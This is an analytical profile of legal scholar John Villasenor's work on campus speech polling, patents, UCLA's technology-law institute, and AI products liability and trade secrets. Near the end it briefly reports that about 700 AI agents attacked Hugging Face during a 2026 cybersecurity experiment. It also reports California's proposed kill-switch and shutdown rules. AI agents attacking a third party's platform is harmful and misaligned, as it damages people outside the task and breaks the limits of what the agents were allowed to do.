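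The press covered the results widely, and polling specialists objected to the sample. Villasenor had used an online panel that people choose to join, so the respondents were not a random sample of students. Cliff Zukin, a former president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, called the survey "junk science" in *The Guardian*. Villasenor defended it, and in 2018 he published a longer analysis in a law journal that compared the students' views with Supreme Court decisions.

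The critics were right about the precision of the numbers. With a random sample of 1,500, a pollster can expect to be within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. That calculation doesn't apply to volunteers, who may differ from other students in ways nobody has measured. The survey is decent evidence that many students misunderstand the First Amendment, because so many got the hate speech question wrong, but it is poor evidence that one American student in five approves of violence, since a fairly small number of careless or unusual respondents could account for much of that figure.

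Villasenor wrote about campus speech again in *Unassailable Ideas* (2020), a book written with the sociologist Ilana Redstone about how unwritten rules and social media shape discussion in American higher education.

### Patent disputes and venture capital

Villasenor's most direct experience of litigation comes from patent cases. In the 2018 dispute, Apple challenged a Qualcomm patent through inter partes review, in which a panel of judges at the US Patent and Trademark Office can cancel a patent if the invention wasn't new or was obvious. Villasenor was presumably Qualcomm's expert. Experts in these reviews usually give written evidence about what a competent engineer would have understood when the inventor applied for the patent, and the other side's lawyers can question them. He also reports testifying in federal district courts, which can award damages, and at the International Trade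 Commission, which can block imports.

A witness learns from this work how lawyers and judges use technical evidence, and how much can depend on the meaning of one word in a patent. It is useful background for his writing on intellectual property, but much less relevant to the Fourth and Fifth Amendments or to who should pay when a product injures someone.

It also creates financial interests. The side that retains an expert normally pays him. Changes in patent law could affect the value of Villasenor's patents and of any startups he has invested in through his venture capital work, and technology regulation could affect those startups too. His CV doesn't name his investments, and universities often own the patents on their professors' inventions, so an outsider can't tell how much he stands to gain or lose. These interests are a good reason to look for disclosures when he writes about patents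 or the regulation of startups, though they aren't evidence that money has influenced his views.

### The Institute for Technology, Law and Policy

The institute opened in January 2020 under Villasenor and Richard Re. The engineering and law schools planned to use it to study the benefits and risks of AI, autonomous vehicles, robotics and digital media, and to bring together their students and faculty. Villasenor told UCLA Samueli that engineering schools had generally been weak in areas where technology meets law, that traditional funding agencies hadn't been very active in those areas, and that the institute "simply wouldn't exist" without donors.

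The donors gave $10.25 million over five years. The Charles Koch Foundation reported that its share was $4 million and made the grant agreement public. According to UCLA Law, the other donors were Brad Jones, the Troesh Family Foundation and the Anthony & Jeanne Pritzker Family Foundation.

The institute's first symposium, on 24 January 2020, was about algorithms in policing and the courts. Oruganti (2020), in *New institute explores implications of modern technology on public policy*, reported that the institute would examine whether judges reach fair sentences when they use algorithms, and would also look at software that maps crime for the police. Bill Kisliuk, a spokesman for the law school, warned that such software could lead to profiling if it directs officers to neighbourhoods where most people belong to one ethnic group. Villasenor thought that defendants have a constitutional right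 to know how an algorithm calculated the risk score a judge uses for bail or sentencing, and that courts generally don't honour that right.

Michael Karanicolas, a specialist in free expression and digital rights, became the institute's first executive director. The original grant would have ended around the start of 2025, and that May the institute appointed Julia Powles to the same post. In *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025), UCLA Law praised her "unflinching analyses" of how technology companies evade and distort regulation. According to UCLA ITLP's *About ITLP*, the institute's current mission is to ensure that people develop, use and regulate new technologies in "socially beneficial, equitable, and accountable ways". In 2020, Villasenor and the donors had put more emphasis on encouraging innovation.

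Much of the teaching now happens in the Information Policy Lab, a practical course where students work on current policy questions. Powles and the technology lawyer Melodi Dinçer recently had them study digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance. The students worked with groups including the National Association of Voice Actors and the Consumer Federation of America, and examined whether the law protects people from unauthorised copies. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy also has a programme on children's online safety and privacy. Powles wants to add research on AI's energy use and on how cities should handle delivery robots, drones and data centres.

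It is hard to tell how much of this work Villasenor leads. UCLA Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*, a July 2026 account of the institute's work, quotes Powles and Villasenor's fellow co-director, Mark McKenna, at length but doesn't mention Villasenor.

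## AI liability and trade secrets, 2014 to the present

Most of Villasenor's writing on AI concerns products liability and trade secrets, two areas of law much older than AI. Products liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages property. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The two can conflict in court, because a person injured by an AI system may need to find out how it works, while the company wants to keep that secret. Villasenor thinks existing law in both areas can handle most of the problems AI creates.

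### Driverless cars

In 2013 and 2014, newspapers were asking whether lawsuits would delay driverless cars or even kill them off. Villasenor thought they wouldn't. In *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (Brookings, 2014), he went through the claims an injured person might bring, mostly with invented examples:

| Claim | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The maker didn't take reasonable care | A company tests automatic brakes only on dry roads, and they fail in the rain |
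| Manufacturing defect | One unit differs from the intended design | One car ships with flawed prototype software |
| Design defect | The maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost | The car gives its driver too little warning to take over |
| Misrepresentation | The buyer relied on false information | An advert says drivers will "very rarely" need to take over, but the car asks every three minutes |
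| Breach of warranty | The product falls short of a promise | A parking system sold for spaces three feet longer than the car needs five |

A person can also sue over a missing safety warning. Under a rule called strict liability, the maker has to pay for some defects even if it took every possible precaution. The California Supreme Court set out the rule in 1963. Two years later the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted it, and nearly every state followed. In 1998 the ALI narrowed its version, tying liability for bad designs and missing warnings to foreseeable risks.

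Courts had worked out the rules case by case as new technologies arrived, and from this history Villasenor saw no reason why they would fail with driverless cars. He concluded that companies could start selling the cars before every question of liability was settled, and that broad statutes to shield manufacturers were unnecessary. He also opposed a federal law overriding the states' rules, which researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, had asked Congress to consider. The federal government would have to guess the right standards, he wrote, and would impose any mistakes on every state. He did want federal safety standards in the long run, partly because state courts could use them to judge liability.

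Villasenor supported a narrow protection from liability for carmakers when another firm later fits their ordinary cars with a self-driving system that fails. An Illinois court wrote in 1996 that a manufacturer isn't liable for dangerous changes to its product after sale unless they were reasonably foreseeable. Once such conversions become common, any carmaker can foresee them, so it might have to pay for the failure of a system it had no part in. Florida, Michigan and the District of Columbia had already passed laws to prevent this.

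The history is stronger evidence that courts can adapt than that they do so quickly, since 35 years passed between the California decision and the ALI's revision. Villasenor partly answers this concern by arguing that the threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to be careful even while the legal details are unsettled.

### Software that keeps learning

In October 2019 Villasenor extended the argument to AI in general, in *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* (Brookings). He called for companies to pay for their AI systems' mistakes, a position that did not obviously favour Microsoft, which helped fund the programme that published the paper. AI raised a new difficulty because courts have traditionally asked whether a product was defective when it left the maker, and a system that keeps learning may become defective after it is sold.

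His main example is a program that looks for abnormalities in MRI scans. If it is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker doesn't tell hospitals what resolution it needs, a misdiagnosis could lead to claims of negligence and failure to warn. If the program learns from thousands of scans and gets better at finding some abnormalities but much worse at finding others, the claim would be for a design defect. If the maker promises that the program will also learn from radiologists' conclusions but forgets to include that feature, it could face claims of misrepresentation, a manufacturing defect and breach of warranty.

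The hardest case is a program that gets better at one task and worse at another. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans with tumours and 100 with aneurysms each year. At first it misses 10% of the tumours and 5% of the aneurysms, or 105 patients in all. A year later it misses 5% of the tumours and 25% of the aneurysms, or 75 patients. The program is better overall, but 20 more people with aneurysms go undiagnosed.

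In design cases, courts often use a risk-utility test to decide whether an alternative design would have reduced the risk without making the product less useful or unnecessarily expensive. Here the maker could probably have tested each update on a fixed set of scans and kept the old version for aneurysms. Villasenor thought courts could use the same test for AI, but would need to consider the changes a system makes to itself as well as the parts people designed.

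Villasenor expected companies to defend themselves by blaming something else, such as the AI or bad data. If a company said that the algorithm had changed on its own, he would answer that the company had marketed the ability to learn as an advantage and priced it into the product, so it should accept the risks too. If a company blamed bad data, he would ask whether it had anticipated the data that the system would receive in ordinary use and built in safeguards. He allowed a possible exception for deliberate sabotage, but not for attacks that the company should have foreseen and guarded against.

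A company can shift blame to users who have clearly misused its product, such as a driver who crashes at twice the speed limit, but not to a hospital that uses the MRI program normally and unintentionally makes it less accurate. Whether the company can shift blame to other suppliers is less clear, since it may have bought the software from a second company that licensed part of it from a third. Villasenor gave no general rule for dividing the cost among them, saying it would depend on technical analysis and on the companies' contracts with each other.

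He thought state courts would need many years to develop AI liability law and would get some cases wrong. To speed up the process and keep state laws consistent, he suggested that the American Law Institute (ALI) or a similar body publish model principles or legislation. The ALI began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, although there is no sign that his paper prompted it.

### Does the old law fit?

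Several legal scholars were less confident in products liability law. Webb (2017) criticised the use of existing products liability tests for autonomous vehicles and proposed a new one. Rachum Twaig (2020) defined AI-based robots partly by their unforeseeable outcomes, and counted products liability among the existing models that fall short.

Villasenor wrote that companies should be responsible even when their products evolve in ways they couldn't foresee, but under the ALI's 1998 approach a design defect requires a foreseeable risk. How far the two conflict depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. The maker of the MRI program may be unable to predict that the program will get worse at finding aneurysms, but it can foresee that a program that keeps learning might get worse at something. If courts accept that as enough, his position works under existing law; otherwise, an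 injured patient would need a stricter rule than the ALI's.

*How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises another difficulty. Because software is intangible, it is often hard to prove that it caused the kind of physical harm that strict liability covers. Lawyers have also struggled to say what standard of care a software developer should meet. Software companies disclaim liability in the contracts users must accept, although courts long ago rejected similar disclaimers for physical products.

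This objection is much stronger against Villasenor's 2019 paper than his 2014 one. Software that controls a car is part of a physical product, and a pedestrian hit by the car never agreed to any contract, whereas a chatbot is not part of a physical product and its user has usually accepted the terms. Some harms from AI also fall outside products liability. The 2019 paper mentions a biased program for judging mortgage applications, but a rejected applicant has suffered no injury or property damage and would normally need to rely on discrimination law.

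Courts and lawmakers have since moved towards treating software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a products liability case proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over a teenager's death. The judge allowed claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. Under the directive, courts should also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

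California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though defendants can still argue about causation and foreseeability. In January 2026 Hancock, a lawyer at Baker Botts, described this as the end of the "autonomous AI" defence, which Villasenor had rejected in 2019. The law supports Villasenor's view of who should pay, but it also weakens his case for leaving such questions to the courts, since a legislature settled this one.

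Scholars still disagree about how much else needs to change. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that few approaches to AI harms hold as much promise as products liability. Tech Policy Press' *First Do No Harm* favours updating US liability laws to cover harms from algorithms. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against the constant calls to "future proof" the law, a self-described contrarian position.

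In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil goes further than Villasenor. He compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even when they were careful. Under this rule, an injured person would not have to prove a defect, which is the hardest thing to prove about a learning system. But a developer would have to pay even if nobody could have made the system safer.

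### Other articles on AI and law

Between 2020 and 2024, Villasenor also wrote law review articles on narrower questions about AI. He and Virginia Foggo wrote about due process when judges use algorithms in sentencing, and about algorithms and housing discrimination. He wrote alone about generative AI in legal practice and, in *Reconceptualizing Conception* (2023), about how patent law could accommodate inventions people make with AI.

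### Owning an algorithm that nobody understands

On 7 May 2025 Villasenor testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets, which he called a vital pillar of American leadership in AI. He pointed out that even companies with "open" models have them. Such a company might publish its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but keep back the data, code and methods that produced them. He also explained that patents aren't enough, because a company can't patent a million lines of source code but can keep them secret, according to the official record of the hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025).

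The most original part of his testimony came from his 2024 article *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*. Trade secret law developed on the assumption that owners know their secrets. An AI system can adapt until its designers no longer understand the algorithm it uses, so he asked whether they can still own it as a trade secret.

Villasenor argued that an AI system's algorithm can be a trade secret even if nobody understands it. He imagined a dishonest employee who has the system print a readable description of its algorithm, then leaves with the description without reading it. At that moment nobody understands the algorithm. The employee later studies the description and builds a competing product. It would make no sense, he argued, if the original company couldn't sue. The legal definition of a trade secret also supports him, because it requires that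 other people not know the information but doesn't mention what the owner knows.

To win a lawsuit, the company also has to describe what the other side took, in enough detail for the defendant to respond, so at some point it has to learn how its own algorithm works. That is easy in Villasenor's story because the system can describe itself accurately, but engineers often can't get a reliable description of how a large neural network reaches its answers. If someone copies the file of weights, the company can identify the file. It would have much more trouble proving that a rival had stolen a method the company itself couldn't explain.

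Christopher Mohr, who represented the software industry at the hearing, called this a "really interesting point" and said the law would have a gap if trade secrets didn't cover such algorithms. Scholars still considered related questions open. In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Sprankling asks whether AI-generated information should qualify for protection and who should own it. Hrdy (2025), in *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence*, lists protection for AI outputs among the main unresolved issues.

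### What companies should have to disclose

Villasenor wanted strict limits on what AI companies must tell the government. His main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order would have required some companies to report how they protected their model weights and where they kept their large computing clusters. Villasenor argued that a government database of such reports would be a prime target for foreign hackers, who could use it to break into the companies. He cited a breach that officials disclosed in 2015, in which hackers stole 21.5 million people's records from government computers.

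Villasenor had been more willing to trust the government with industrial secrets in 2011, when he proposed a federal database of chip suppliers. A list of suppliers is less useful to an attacker than a description of security measures. But if the encryption he suggested then could make the supplier database safe enough, it is unclear why it couldn't do the same for reports on AI security.

Villasenor didn't oppose all transparency. He objected most to rules that would make companies reveal a system's inner workings before there was any sign of a flaw. Where disclosure to the government was necessary, he wanted an express promise of confidentiality. When Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether disclosure rules could avoid exposing trade secrets, Villasenor said they generally could, but that it probably depended on the sector.

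Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more optimistic. In her written testimony, which CSET published, she said the government had a critical interest in both protecting leading AI companies' secrets and monitoring what they build, and that it could do both. She told the subcommittee that the information companies most need to protect hardly overlaps with what outsiders most need to know. Companies most need to protect their models, algorithms and datasets, while outsiders most need to know about safety tests, the goals companies train models to pursue, how companies manage risks and how they use AI internally.

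Where the two do overlap, Toner suggested that independent auditors inspect the information at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. That is a good answer to Villasenor's worry about hackers, because the government wouldn't need to hold a copy. An auditor could still leak something, but a single leak would probably expose one company rather than the whole industry.

Several states have since required more disclosure. CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* describes SB 53, a 2025 California law that set transparency requirements for advanced models but lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. By October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*,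 Keller and Aplin warn against removing trade secret protection wherever the public interest is strong, an approach they expect to be uncertain and ineffective.

Villasenor also wanted limits on what companies can claim as trade secrets. An engineer who leaves an AI company can't take its algorithms, he said, but must be free to use general knowledge and skill to write new ones elsewhere. Many AI startups began that way, so companies that claim too much can hold back competition.

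A company also should not use trade secrets to avoid liability. If an AI system injures someone, outside experts may need to examine its source code and lawyers may need to question its designers. Villasenor proposed using a protective order, in which a judge limits who can see the information. Darrell Issa, the subcommittee's Republican chair, had opened the hearing by calling such an order "just a promise" and saying that people had historically broken it. Without some arrangement of this kind, though, many of the products liability claims that Villasenor described in 2019 would be very hard to prove.

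### "Fear-based regulation"

Near the end of his written testimony, Villasenor criticised what he called fear-based regulation. He rejected the idea that AI is an existential threat to humanity and the idea that governments should slow it to a pace set by policymakers. He argued that rival countries wouldn't slow down, so the United States would lose its lead. He compared AI to the internet, which criminals also use, and said that if the government had deliberately held back the internet's growth in the mid-1990s, it would have done far more harm than good.

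He then pointed out that many existing laws already apply to AI. For instance, a bank violates the Fair Housing Act if it uses an AI system that discriminates in home loans. He accepted that some new rules might make sense, but he would limit them to harms from AI that existing laws don't address and design them to avoid collateral damage.

Villasenor gave no reasons for dismissing the existential threat, although much of his case depends on that dismissal. If the worst AI accidents are about as bad as a car crash or a misdiagnosis, courts can compensate the victims, and the fear of lawsuits will make companies more careful. But lawsuits are a much weaker deterrent if an accident could cost far more than any company can pay, and the case for rules that apply in advance is then stronger. The comparison with the internet doesn't show which of these is true of AI.

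California has since moved towards the kind of regulation Villasenor opposed. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity experiment. The Daily Bruin's *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom responded in September by ordering recommendations for independent safety audits and a way to shut down advanced models. Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026) reported that in November he proposed emergency shutdown powers and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. The state's attorney general and a state senator then introduced a bill with "speed limits" to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*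 (2026).

Villasenor doesn't appear to have commented publicly on any of this. The Daily Bruin interviewed two other UCLA lecturers about Newsom's order in October. Its July article, *California’s AI regulations could shift with November governor’s race, experts say* (2026), quotes law professor Andrew Selbst and law lecturer Alex Alben, among others. Villasenor's last known statements on AI regulation are his 2025 testimony and written answers he sent the subcommittee afterwards, so his objections to slowing AI down apparently date from at least a year before the Hugging Face attack.
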